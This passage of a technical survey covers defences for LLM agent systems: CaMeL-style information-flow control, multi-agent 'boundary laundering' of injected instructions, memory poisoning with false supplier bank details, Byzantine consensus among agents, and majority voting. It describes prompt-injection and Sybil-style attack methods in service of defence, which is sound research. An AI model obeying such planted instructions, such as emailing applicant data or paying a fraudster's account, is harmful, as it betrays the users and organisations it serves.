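*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, co-written by CaMeL developer Ilia Shumailov, responds to both points. It concedes that its extension of CaMeL inherits the faulty tracking. The argument for the design assumes correct tracking, so the flaw affects only the software. The extension avoids the other leak because it does not retry failed programs.

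*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that strong guarantees about information flow are hard to establish partly because of Python's flexible types and error handling. Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language and proved a noninterference theorem for every program in it. Under this theorem, changing data that an observer may not see does not change the probability of any outcome the observer can see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem also covers untrusted data and trusted outcomes, so it rules out branch steering, which control-flow integrity permits. Endorsing a value, which means treating it as trustworthy, relaxes this protection for that value, but another theorem shows that it does not make the value less secret. The proofs are written in Lean and apply to the interpreter that runs the agents. They treat the language model as a source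 of random answers, so they hold whatever answers it gives.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different gap. A CaMeL policy sees one tool call at a time and cannot express a rule about the whole task. Their system translates the plan into a finite model before any tool runs, and a model checker then examines every path. A rule for the invoice might be

AG(open_invoice ⇒ AF(pay ∨ reject)),

which means that on every path, whenever the agent opens an invoice, it later pays or rejects it. This is a liveness property of the plan. It doesn't establish that the bank carries out the payment.

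The model checker could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies in the AgentDojo tasks. The other six depended at least partly on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. In a separate test for a computer security team, the checker caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not express, so the test confirms the difference but gives little evidence of how often real plans break such rules. When a plan fails, the planning model receives the path that breaks the rule and can repair the plan. The checker can also reject a safe plan because it considers paths through loops that the program would never take.

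### Passing data from one agent to another

Untrusted text can still direct a system's actions even when each agent is protected separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all ran CaMeL and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never passed this text to its planning model, but it inserted the summary into a message asking the third agent to "Send this summary to Julie". The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model received the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

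They call this boundary laundering, because the data loses its untrusted label as it passes between agents. It is hard to avoid, because they prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, some user request will produce a plan that depends on that data. They assume only that agents can use one tool's result in a call to another tool or agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction that the receiving agent's planning model can read and a set of variables hidden from that model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and keeps the labels on the variables. The first agent's plan and the instructions it sends depend only on the user's request. The plans of the agents that receive those instructions therefore depend only on trusted information, and the same reasoning applies at each further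 level.

On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against individual CaMeL agents relied on boundary laundering. On the maintenance tasks, task success fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Extending it to agents that communicate as equals or share a message queue remains an open problem. A supplier's agent is not part of the buyer's hierarchy, so the buyer would have to treat its entire message as data.

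SAFEFLOW takes a simpler approach to labels, which also covers equals. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, give every user, agent, outside source and piece of information a single number, where a lower number means greater trust and greater sensitivity. Three rules govern what an agent may do with a piece of information:

- if the two numbers are equal, it may read the information and act on it;
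- if the information has a higher number, it may read it but may not act on it without verification;
- if the information has a lower number, it may not read it.

An invoice from an unknown supplier would have a high number, so the buyer's agent could read it but not pay it. But the same invoice may contain confidential prices, which would require a low number, and one number cannot represent trust and secrecy separately. CaMeL avoids this conflict by recording sources and permitted readers in separate labels.

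The larger difference is who can lift a restriction. In SAFEFLOW, a verifier can raise the trust level of information after checking its content, its relevance to the task and the log of how it was produced. In the experiments, this verifier was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user and the outside environment both started at trust level 3 and the acting agent at level 2, so the rules alone did not distinguish a genuine request from a planted one, and the system relied largely on the verifier's judgement to do so.

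Agents can also earn a better level by behaving well over their last 100 actions. If every action counted equally and the trust score were a simple average with the published starting values, 49 good actions would pass the suggested threshold of 0.98. An attacker could behave well for that long to gain trust, although SAFEFLOW weights actions on sensitive information differently.

In 332 scenarios with misleading screens and hidden instructions, ten models took unsafe actions between 56.3% and 78.9% of the time without SAFEFLOW, depending on the model. With SAFEFLOW, none took an unsafe action, and correct completions rose to more than 92% for every model. For a single model, 332 scenarios without an unsafe action support a failure rate below about 0.9% on similar scenarios, but they don't rule out a new attack that deceives the verifier.

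### Instructions that wait in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a planted instruction can persist in those notes. Suppose the buyer's agent reads a false notice of the supplier's new bank details in March and saves it. In June it pays the supplier using its notes, which don't record that the account details came from an untrusted document.

Jiang and colleagues propose PerMIT, which tracks this origin in stored memory. Its protected agent plans and uses tools but receives untrusted memory only as opaque handles, which refer to the contents without revealing them. A second model can search the contents but has no tools. To use the saved account, the agent must send it to a confirmation gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The user or a language model then accepts or rejects the value. Unlike CaMeL, PerMIT lets the agent revise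 its plan after it learns a confirmed value.

Two theorems describe what this achieves. The first, action integrity, states that every input to a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. A saved note therefore cannot direct a payment to the account ending in 8832 unless the user confirms that account for the payment tool.

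The second theorem, reasoning integrity, compares two runs with the same starting point, typed inputs, random choices and schedule, but with different untrusted memories:

if the gate's displays and decisions are the same in both runs, then the agent's behaviour is the same.

Here, behaviour means the agent's memory operations, tool calls and replies. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through something shown at the gate, where a reviewer could in principle notice it. Both theorems assume that the system labels data by its true source, that nobody can alter stored entries and that the display is accurate. Action integrity also depends on treating each confirmation as genuine authorisation.

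Jiang and colleagues report that they checked the single-user core of both theorems in Lean, for runs of any length. For memory that many users share, they rely on written proofs and simulations. They provide the Lean files only on request until publication, so most readers cannot yet inspect them.

A confirmation permits more than the payment approvals described earlier, because a confirmed value stays valid for the same tool whatever the task, time or other inputs. If the user confirms an account for a $50 refund, the agent can later use that account for a $10,000 payment without asking about it again. If the user confirms 10000 as a reference number, the agent could even use it as an amount. The buyer would still need a payment gate that checks the invoice, amount and account together.

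PerMIT also treats whatever the reviewer accepts as trusted, even if it is false. Jiang and colleagues state that trust here concerns origin and authorisation, not factual correctness. Both theorems still hold even if a convincing letter about new bank details leads a user to confirm a fraudster's account.

The experiments provide limited evidence about how well reviewers stop attacks. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an instruction in one session and triggers it in another, no attack succeeded when language models reviewed the requests. But even when the gate accepted every request, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model, so the reviewers had few attacks to stop. All the reported attack rates are multiples of five percentage points, which suggests about 20 attempts in each setting. If so, observing no successful attacks only supports a true success rate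 below about 14%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested attacks that adapt to the reviewers.

When users share memory, a mistaken confirmation can affect other users too. Once enough people have confirmed an entry for a tool, later users can rely on it without checking it. If an entry needs 14 confirmations and an attacker controls four of the reviewers, the other ten must all miss the deception for the attack to succeed. If each of them had a 30% chance of missing it, all ten would do so about six times in a million if their mistakes were independent, but up to 30% of the time if the mistakes had a common cause.

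The full analysis also covers disputed entries, which go to a panel of reviewers. For one illustrative setting, it shows that the chance of accepting a poisoned entry is at most 0.896% per attempt. Requiring more initial confirmations cannot remove the part of this risk that comes from the panel. In the simulations, correlated mistakes raised the risks of accepting poisoned entries and removing good ones, so Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

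## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

Suppose the buyer spreads its approvals over four agents run by different companies, so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot approve a false payment. Each agent reads the evidence, and all four must record the same answer, "pay" or "hold". If two record "pay" and two record "hold", the payment tool and the accounts department may act on different answers. A Byzantine agent could cause this split by sending "pay" to some of the others and "hold" to the rest.

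Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list its three requirements:

- agreement: no two correct agents decide on different values;
- validity: the decided value is one that a correct agent proposed;
- termination: every correct agent eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Meeting two of the three is easy. Agents that never decide satisfy agreement and validity but not termination. Agents that always answer "hold" satisfy agreement and termination, but they violate validity when all of them proposed "pay".

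The classical theorems often use a weaker form of validity, which requires only that if all honest agents start with the same value, they decide on that value. The two forms are equivalent only when there are two possible answers, which matters for several of the experiments below.

### Three parties and one traitor

In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that exact agreement among N agents, of which B are Byzantine, is possible only if

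N ≥ 3B + 1.

Tolerating one Byzantine agent therefore requires four agents in total, and tolerating two requires seven. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the conditions under which these numbers hold. The network is synchronous, so messages arrive within a known time. Every agent can reach every other, and a receiver always knows which agent sent a message. Messages carry no signatures, so an agent can lie about what it heard from another agent.

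To see why three parties are too few, suppose a finance director sends an order to two agents, X and Y, which must act alike. X and Y then tell each other what they heard. Consider two cases:

1. The director is honest and sends "pay" to both. Y is the traitor and tells X that the director said "hold". X must pay, because an honest director ordered it.
2. The director is the traitor and sends "pay" to X and "hold" to Y. Y honestly tells X that it heard "hold".

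X receives the same messages in both cases, so it must pay in both. In case 2, Y hears "hold" from the director and "pay" from X. Y can't rule out that the director is honest and X is lying, so Y must hold. X and Y are both honest in case 2, but X pays and Y doesn't. More rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep its lies consistent. No consensus protocol for three agents can exist either, because X and Y could solve this problem by running it on the orders they received.

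The threshold is higher than the 2B + 1 agents needed for an honest majority because an honest agent must also work out who is lying. Anand and Pappas explain the threshold as ensuring an honest majority, but that was not enough in this example, where two of the three parties were honest. Signatures remove this particular confusion because Y could not forge the director's "hold".

### Slow agents and crashed agents

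The threshold assumes that messages arrive on time. In an asynchronous network, a message can take any length of time. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement, validity and termination in such a network if one agent might crash, even if no agent lies.

Agents cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. If they wait for an agent that has crashed, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without one that is only slow, it may decide differently. The proof starts from a situation in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that some order of message delivery always leads to another such situation. Message delays can therefore postpone the decision forever. This rules out a guarantee that every execution reaches a decision, but executions that never reach one may be very rare.

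Slow agents are a common problem with language models. Ruan and colleagues timed three models on competition mathematics problems, and the fastest took about 6 seconds per round while the slowest took about 371. A protocol with a one-minute time limit would therefore have treated working agents as crashed. Excluding one model would not have solved the problem, because on easier problems each of the three was sometimes the slowest.

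Practical protocols weaken the guarantee of termination. Paxos and Raft, which keep copies of databases consistent, assume partial synchrony, meaning that delays eventually become bounded, but at an unknown time. Agreement holds however long the delays last, but termination is guaranteed only once they are bounded. When a time limit expires, these protocols start a new attempt and do not count the silence as a vote, so a badly chosen limit can delay the decision but cannot make agents decide differently. Other protocols use random choices and finish with probability 1. The randomness in a language model's output does not automatically provide this guarantee, because the proofs for these protocols depend on exactly when and how the agents make their random choices.

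With Byzantine agents and uncertain delays, the 3B + 1 threshold applies even when messages are signed. Suppose there are four agents and one may be Byzantine. The protocol can wait for only three replies, because the fourth may never come. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of them honest. If each honest agent supports only one value, the two groups cannot decide differently. With three agents, the protocol could wait for only two replies. Two groups of two might share only the Byzantine agent, which could support "pay" in one group and "hold" in the other.

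### When language models choose the messages

These theorems are all about agents that follow fixed rules. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested what happens when language models decide for themselves what to propose. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round it proposed a number with a reason, saw the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had anything to gain from a particular number. A consensus counted as valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

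Without any hostile agents, only 41.6% of the runs ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Most failures were timeouts. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Merely warning the agents that hostile agents might exist reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. The paper reports 600 runs in total, but 12 settings at 25 runs each would make 300, so the precision of these figures is uncertain.

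Ordinary software could have solved the version of the game with no hostile agents in one round. Every agent would send its starting number to all the others, and all would adopt the lowest. The models failed because they shared no such rule and kept adjusting to one another.

The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent made the success rate collapse. The honest agents rarely agreed on an invalid number and usually failed to agree at all. These attackers were weaker than the traitor in the three-party example because they had to send the same message to everyone. The stopping rule may have caused some of the failures. With three hostile agents, stopping took eight of the eleven votes, so if the hostile agents voted to continue, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

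This is a reason for the buyer to let the models propose answers and have ordinary software run the consensus protocol. If all four approvers report to one gate that the buyer trusts, the gate can count their votes. A consensus protocol is necessary when no such gate exists, for example because several companies share the decision and none will accept another's gate. It is also useful when the buyer runs several copies of its own gate, which must all hold the same list of used approvals even if one copy breaks down.

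### Discarding the highest and lowest values

When agents have to agree on a number, software can limit the influence of hostile agents by trimming. Each agent sorts the values it has received and discards the B highest and B lowest.

Suppose four agents estimate how many hours a job should have taken, and report 12, 14, 15 and 50. With B = 1, trimming removes 12 and 50 and leaves 14 and 15, whose average is 14.5. The average of all four would be 22.75. This discards an honest estimate, 12, along with the false one, but every remaining value lies within the range of the honest estimates, because any hostile value outside that range must be among the B highest or B lowest. A hostile agent could avoid being trimmed by reporting 13, but 13 is between the honest 12 and 14, so it does little harm.

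A traitor can also send a different number to each honest agent:

| Agent's own estimate | Number from the traitor | Values after trimming | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 14, 15 | 14.5 |
| 14 | 0 | 12, 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 | 14, 14 | 14 |

The honest estimates were 3 hours apart and are now 1.5 hours apart. With four agents and one traitor, each further round of trimming and averaging at least halves the gap. This is approximate agreement, which brings the honest agents' numbers as close together as required but does not make them identical. Rounding the final numbers can still leave them different, since 13.4 becomes 13 and 13.6 becomes 14.

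Anand and Pappas tested trimming with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, which had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The classical threshold allows up to seven Byzantine agents in this setup, but without trimming, the honest agents often failed to agree well below that limit. With six Byzantine agents, none of 30 runs reached agreement, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. When software trimmed the values before the models saw them, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

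The evidence for this result is limited. Each setting had only 10 or 30 trials, and even 30 successes out of 30 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The researchers also told the hostile agents to push towards 0 or 50, the values that trimming removes, and did not tell them about the filter. Trimming worked even with more hostile agents than the threshold allows, which Anand and Pappas attribute to this weak attack. They expect that an attacker proposing values inside the honest range could evade the filter.

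The classical theorem about trimming also does not cover these agents, because it assumes that each agent calculates its next value by a fixed rule, such as an average. Here a language model chose the number after seeing the trimmed list. If software calculated the average, the theorem would apply, and this step would no longer need a language model.

The percentages in the two studies are not comparable either. Anand and Pappas count any run in which all honest agents end with the same number, so agents that ignored every message and always answered 25 would score 100%. Berdoz and colleagues require the agreed number to be one that an honest agent started with, which no protocol could guarantee under attack. Suppose nine agents propose nine different numbers, and one of them is hostile but behaves like the rest. Whichever number the group picks might be the hostile agent's. The weaker form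 of validity in the classical theorems falls between these two definitions in strictness.

### Tests with stronger models

The models in both studies were small. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gave larger models a similar task without hostile agents. Between 4 and 16 agents, each able to message only its neighbours in a network, had to choose the same value, 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, o4-mini in 92% of cases and Llama 4 Scout in 67%. Language models therefore do not inherently fail to agree when no agent is hostile. The task was also easier than agreeing on a number up to 50, because any shared answer counted. Copies of one model might all choose 1 by default, without using the messages.

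Newer models still have trouble when each agent holds only part of the evidence. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 and three Claude 5.5 models, again without hostile agents. Six agents had to estimate how many workers a company needed in each of three roles. Two of their facts overlapped because they described the same contract in different units, and another contract had been cancelled. The group's decision was the median of its members' estimates.

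When the agents could explain their estimates, the group's median estimate was accurate in 68.3% of 240 runs, but the members were also within one worker of each other on every role in only 38.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 met both conditions in all 40 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 40. When the agents could exchange only numbers, 15.4% of the runs ended in agreement on a wrong answer. The agents ran with low reasoning effort and had not been told to agree, so the study shows how far they converge on their own, not how well they could follow an instruction to reach consensus.

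Agents also agree on wrong answers in other settings. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of agents the answers that people had brought to discussions of a logic puzzle. The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people had. In a version of the puzzle whose answer the models could not have memorised, groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on incorrect answers. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports simulations with up to 10,000 agents. For four of the eight models tested, the populations confidently adopted false claims. These results are consistent with the theory of consensus, because none of its three requirements is that the agreed answer be true.

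### From numbers to verdicts and plans

The 3B + 1 threshold applies to any values that software can compare exactly, so agents can also use a consensus protocol to agree on bank accounts, verdicts or the text of a contract. Trimming requires values with an order and meaningful distances between them. Most of these lack them, so software can only count how many agents gave each answer. For example, averaging the account endings 1107 and 8832 gives 4969.5, which isn't a valid ending, and "pay", "hold" and "investigate" have no highest value to discard.

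Agreement is harder to measure when agents write their plans in ordinary language. One agent may write "pay after checking the delivery" and another "confirm receipt, then transfer the money". The two agree, but a consensus protocol treats the texts as different values. Gao notes that measuring consensus on open-ended decisions requires a validated way of turning statements into positions. The simplest remedy is to have agents choose from a fixed list of verdicts, but then the record leaves out their reasons.

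Xu and colleagues tried to include the reasons in the protocol whose tie-break rule two hostile agents had exploited. A smaller model, called an encoder, turns each agent's explanation into a list of numbers, so that explanations with similar meanings should lie close together. If enough of them do, the agents sign a digest of the verdict and a numerical summary of the reasons. The study separates four claims that a reader might make about the result, where f is the number of Byzantine agents allowed for:

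| Claim | What it means for a verdict of "pay" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bytes | Honest agents computed exactly the same record | Whether the record is sensible |
| Valid certificate | At least 2f + 1 different agents signed, so at least f + 1 honest ones did | Whether the other honest agents disagreed |
| Similar meaning | The signed summary is close to the honest explanations behind it | Whether those explanations represent the majority |
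| Correct verdict | "Pay" is the answer that most honest agents gave | Whether the evidence misled them |

None of these claims implies the next. The tie-break case met the conditions for the first three, but most of the honest agents had given a different verdict. Even the fourth claim concerns only what the honest agents believe, and a forged delivery note could mislead them.

It is hard to get identical bytes from an encoder. When the researchers ran the same encoder on the same texts in a second computing environment, the numbers differed by less than one part in a million. A difference this small does not affect meaning, but it can completely change the digest, in which case honest agents would sign different records.

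A more basic problem with the test for similar meaning is that honest explanations can differ more from one another than a false one differs from them. The protocol accepted explanations within an angle of 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees), but a tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of their group. Of the attacks designed to blend in, which kept the majority's verdict but gave corrupted reasons, 90% passed the test. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from a pilot study with ten tasks and 40 attacks. A simpler test, based on the wording of the explanations, caught many more attacks. Stricter rules for the form of the answer also reduced the spread of honest explanations about twentyfold. The buyer could apply such rules by asking approvers to fill in fields for the order number, delivery date and account instead of writing a paragraph.

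Vote counting can provide a guarantee about the verdict itself. Xu and colleagues prove that if at most f agents are hostile and the winning verdict leads the runner-up by more than f votes, it is also the honest agents' most common choice. Removing the hostile votes shrinks the lead by at most f, so the winner stays ahead. With ten agents and f = 2, a result of seven to three is safe because the honest votes must favour the winner by at least five to three. If the result is six to four, the honest agents might be tied at four each.

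This rule leaves more cases undecided. On 50 tasks, the share with a decision fell from 90% to 72%, and from 92% to 64% when the hostile agents could read the honest answers before voting. Xu and colleagues also prove that, once a protocol offers this guarantee, checking the meaning of the reasons cannot settle more cases. A plain count with the same required lead decides exactly the same tasks. Checking the reasons can make the record more informative, but it does not make the verdict safer.

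### Protocols that try to find the best answer

Other designs are meant to get agents to agree on a good answer, rather than on just any answer. Ruan and colleagues argue that a majority among language models can be temporary. In their example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a problem whose solution is 13. After the agents read one another's reasoning, the first switches to 13, which becomes the majority answer. A system that took the majority answer after the first round would have wrongly returned 17.

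In the Aegean protocol, a leader collects answers from a majority of the agents and sends them all back to every agent for revision. Users can require that a minimum number of agents give the same answer for several rounds in a row before the leader returns it. If two agents must agree for two rounds, the early majority for 17 does not count. Aegean replaces the usual requirement of agreement with a rule that later answers are never worse than earlier ones. It assumes that agents may crash but do not lie, so its guarantee does not cover a Byzantine approver.

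The proof assumes that an agent that sees several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's measurements contradict this. On competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54.4% after seeing the answers and reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which had solved 70%. If the assumption held, Llama would have reached at least 70%. The improvement is large, but it does not establish the guarantee about quality. The claim that Aegean responds faster is better supported, because the speedup comes from not waiting for the slowest agents.

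Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. Each evaluator scores every answer on five criteria. Software then combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' scores. With only one criterion, this would be the ordinary median.

Suppose three honest evaluators give answer X scores of 80, 82 and 84, and give a bad answer 20, 25 and 30. Two hostile evaluators give X zero and the bad answer 100. The medians are 80 for X and 30 for the bad answer, so X still wins. Now suppose the honest evaluators give a rival answer Y scores of 78, 81 and 85, and the hostile evaluators give it 100. Y's median is 85, so it beats X, even though X has the higher median among the honest scores. A minority of evaluators can therefore change a close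 decision but cannot make a clearly bad answer win. The design needs honest majorities rather than the stricter 3B + 1, because it assumes a synchronous network and signed messages.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives. The agent discards a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided that they score below its own answer, and then revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method instead gave more weight to agents that reported high confidence, which a hostile agent can simply claim.

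The researchers tested this on competition mathematics with four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three hostile ones, which is more hostile agents than the classical threshold allows in a group of seven. After six rounds, most of the honest agents had the right answer on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under the method that trusts reported confidence. This is a strong result against false confidence, but the study measured correct answers rather than formal agreement and used only one kind of attack. All four honest agents had solved every problem before any discussion, so a majority vote on the seven initial answers would have been right every time, and even the protected discussion made the results somewhat worse on this test.

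Receiver-side scoring prevents an attacker from setting its own confidence score, but the score then depends on the receiver's judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and remain wrong. In the invoice example, an approver that accepts a forged delivery note as genuine would give a high score to the agent that relied on it.

### When nobody knows how many agents are faulty

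Every threshold in this section compares the number of faulty agents with the total. In an open network, the buyer may know neither number. Suppose seven honest companies each run one agent and an attacker runs three. The total of ten just meets the 3B + 1 threshold. If the attacker registers a fourth agent, the total rises to eleven, but tolerating four Byzantine agents requires thirteen. Creating many false identities this way is called a Sybil attack. With A2A, another identity may require little more than another Agent Card. Signatures don't prevent the attack, since each false agent can have its own valid key.

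Adding honest agents is a poor defence, because the attacker can offset every two of them with only about one new identity. Requiring a deposit for each identity helps only if the attacker would lose more than the fraud brings in. A closed list of members is safer if each company whose identity the buyer has checked gets one vote. Ten agents from four companies would then count as four voters, which is enough to tolerate one dishonest company, however many agents it runs.

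Even with a closed list, the buyer has to guess how many members might be faulty. If the guess is too low, trimming can fail badly. With estimates of 12, 14, 15, 50 and 50, removing one value from each end leaves 14, 15 and 50, which average over 26. A guess that is too high does less damage. Anand and Pappas had their software discard six values from each end when there were zero, two or four hostile agents, and every run reached agreement. With no hostile agents, it discarded 12 of 15 honest values. For exact agreement, planning for six Byzantine agents requires 19 agents in total.

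The number of faulty agents can also change from one invoice to the next. A prompt injection can make an honest approver behave arbitrarily, and the same text may affect every approver that uses the same model. The buyer might safely assume one faulty agent out of four on ordinary invoices, but have all four fail on an invoice that an attacker has prepared.

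## Majority voting over agents' answers

Majority voting is meant to produce a correct answer, whereas a consensus protocol makes honest agents record the same answer, whether or not it is true. Several agents work on the same question, and ordinary software counts their answers and selects the most common one. The probability that this answer is correct depends on how often the agents err and how often they err together. The voting rule controls neither, so it can't guarantee a correct answer in every execution. The calculations below assume that no agent is hostile.

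### Two out of three

Suppose three approvers decide whether the $10,000 invoice matches the order. Each gives the wrong verdict with probability p, independently of the others. The only verdicts are "pay" and "hold", so two wrong approvers always agree with each other and outvote the third. The vote fails if exactly two approvers err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

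If three approvers err independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time, and all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. Voting helps only if each approver is wrong less than 50% of the time. If each were wrong 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 65% of the time.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that voting works better when wrong answers can differ from one another. Suppose agents choose among five accounts and pick the right one 40% of the time, but their errors spread evenly over the other four. Each wrong account gets about 15% of the votes, so the right one wins with enough independent votes. The advantage disappears if most of the errors go to one wrong account, such as the one in the small print.

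Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend the formula to common-cause failure. Suppose half of each approver's failures have a shared cause, such as a blurred scan that all three have to read. This cause affects 5% of invoices, and all three approvers fail on those. On the remaining 95%, each approver fails independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its total failure rate at 10%. The two-out-of-three formula turns 5.3% into 0.8%, so the chance that the vote fails is

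5% + 95% × 0.8% ≈ 5.8%.

More approvers would reduce the 0.8% but not the 5%.

The counter can fail too, for example by treating "$10,000" and "10000.00" as different answers. If the approvers are independent but the counter fails 5% of the time, the total failure rate is 5% + 95% × 2.8%, or about 7.7%. If the approvers are also not independent, the rate is about 10.5%, and a single approver would be more reliable than the vote.

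### A million steps without an error

Voting can achieve much more when a long task consists of small steps. An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps has almost no chance of completing a million steps correctly, but a vote at every step can remove an error before the next step relies on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

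Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

1. An agent receives a fixed strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new positions.
2. Software discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text) or has the wrong format.
3. The system keeps requesting answers until one is three votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning positions go to the agent for the next move.

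If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and each vote is right with probability p, then requiring a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9%, the chance of completing every move correctly is about 35% for a lead of two and 99.9% for a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

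MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. If the moves count as independent trials, this supports an error rate below about three in a million per voted step for steps of this kind.

The calculation assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step and that repeated samples err independently. The errors were not quite independent. In an early test, two runs over the same 10,000 moves shared no errors, but at one error per 1,000 moves, each run would have contained only about ten. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted responses instead of repairing them reduced these shared errors.

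Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent a correct strategy, so the experiment tested only whether agents can carry out a strategy they are given. They also acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply similar ideas to checking invoices, routing support requests and analysing contracts. Their system, named after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million, uses a planning model to split each task into atomic actions, each with a single correct output that someone can check. It collects five answers for each action from a mix of small models. Software groups answers with similar meanings and accepts the largest group if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise it requests up to four more answers at a time, to a maximum of thirteen in total. The analysis assumes that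 each agent errs less than half the time, that errors are independent, and that wrong answers rarely match.

Patel and colleagues report that the error rate per action fell from 5% for a single agent to 0.11% with five votes and 3.4 per million with up to thirteen. Their appendix says that these rates follow directly from the binomial formula, the general form of the two-out-of-three calculation, so they are predictions rather than counts of observed errors. For thirteen independent agents that each err 5% of the time, the formula gives about one error per million actions, not 3.4. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would take almost 900,000 actions without an error.

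The published voting rule doesn't fit the calculation either. Three votes out of five make 60%, so if three agents give the same wrong answer, the rule accepts it without requesting more votes. With yes-or-no questions, this would happen about 1,160 times in a million. In the paper's examples, the system requests extra votes after splits of 3–2 and even 4–1, so the software may follow a stricter rule than the published one.

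Correlated errors are a bigger problem. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models always err together. At that correlation, their formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of about 0.4% (0.08 × 5%), more than 1,000 times the claimed rate. Solving the formula for thirteen agents gives a maximum tolerable correlation of about 0.00005, but they conclude that the system can tolerate about 0.99.

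### Which steps are small and checkable enough?

Both designs need steps that agents usually get right and answers that software can compare. Reading the amount on an invoice is a good example, because the buyer can measure the error rate on old invoices with known amounts, and software can compare two amounts exactly. Deciding whether a supplier is genuine is also a single question, but all the agents may lack the same crucial fact, and splitting the question into smaller ones won't supply it.

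A vote is often unnecessary if software can check a step directly. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, an agent added up an invoice column incorrectly and the system collected nine votes to settle the total, although a spreadsheet would have been cheaper and more reliable. Voting is more useful for steps that people can check only slowly, such as reading a poor scan or matching a product description to a catalogue.

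A split vote can show that a step is too hard. In the Six Sigma study, agents disagreed enough to require extra votes on about 11% of actions. Independent agents with a 5% error rate would split 3–2 or worse only about 2% of the time, so some actions were probably much harder than others. One vote on whether a security flaw was "critical" or "high" ended 6–3. Such a question may have no single correct answer, and the buyer would learn more from a human reviewer than from four more votes.

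Someone also has to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results with agents that divided large multiplication problems on their own, but they don't establish how many important problems can be divided this way.

### Three models and nine chemical substances

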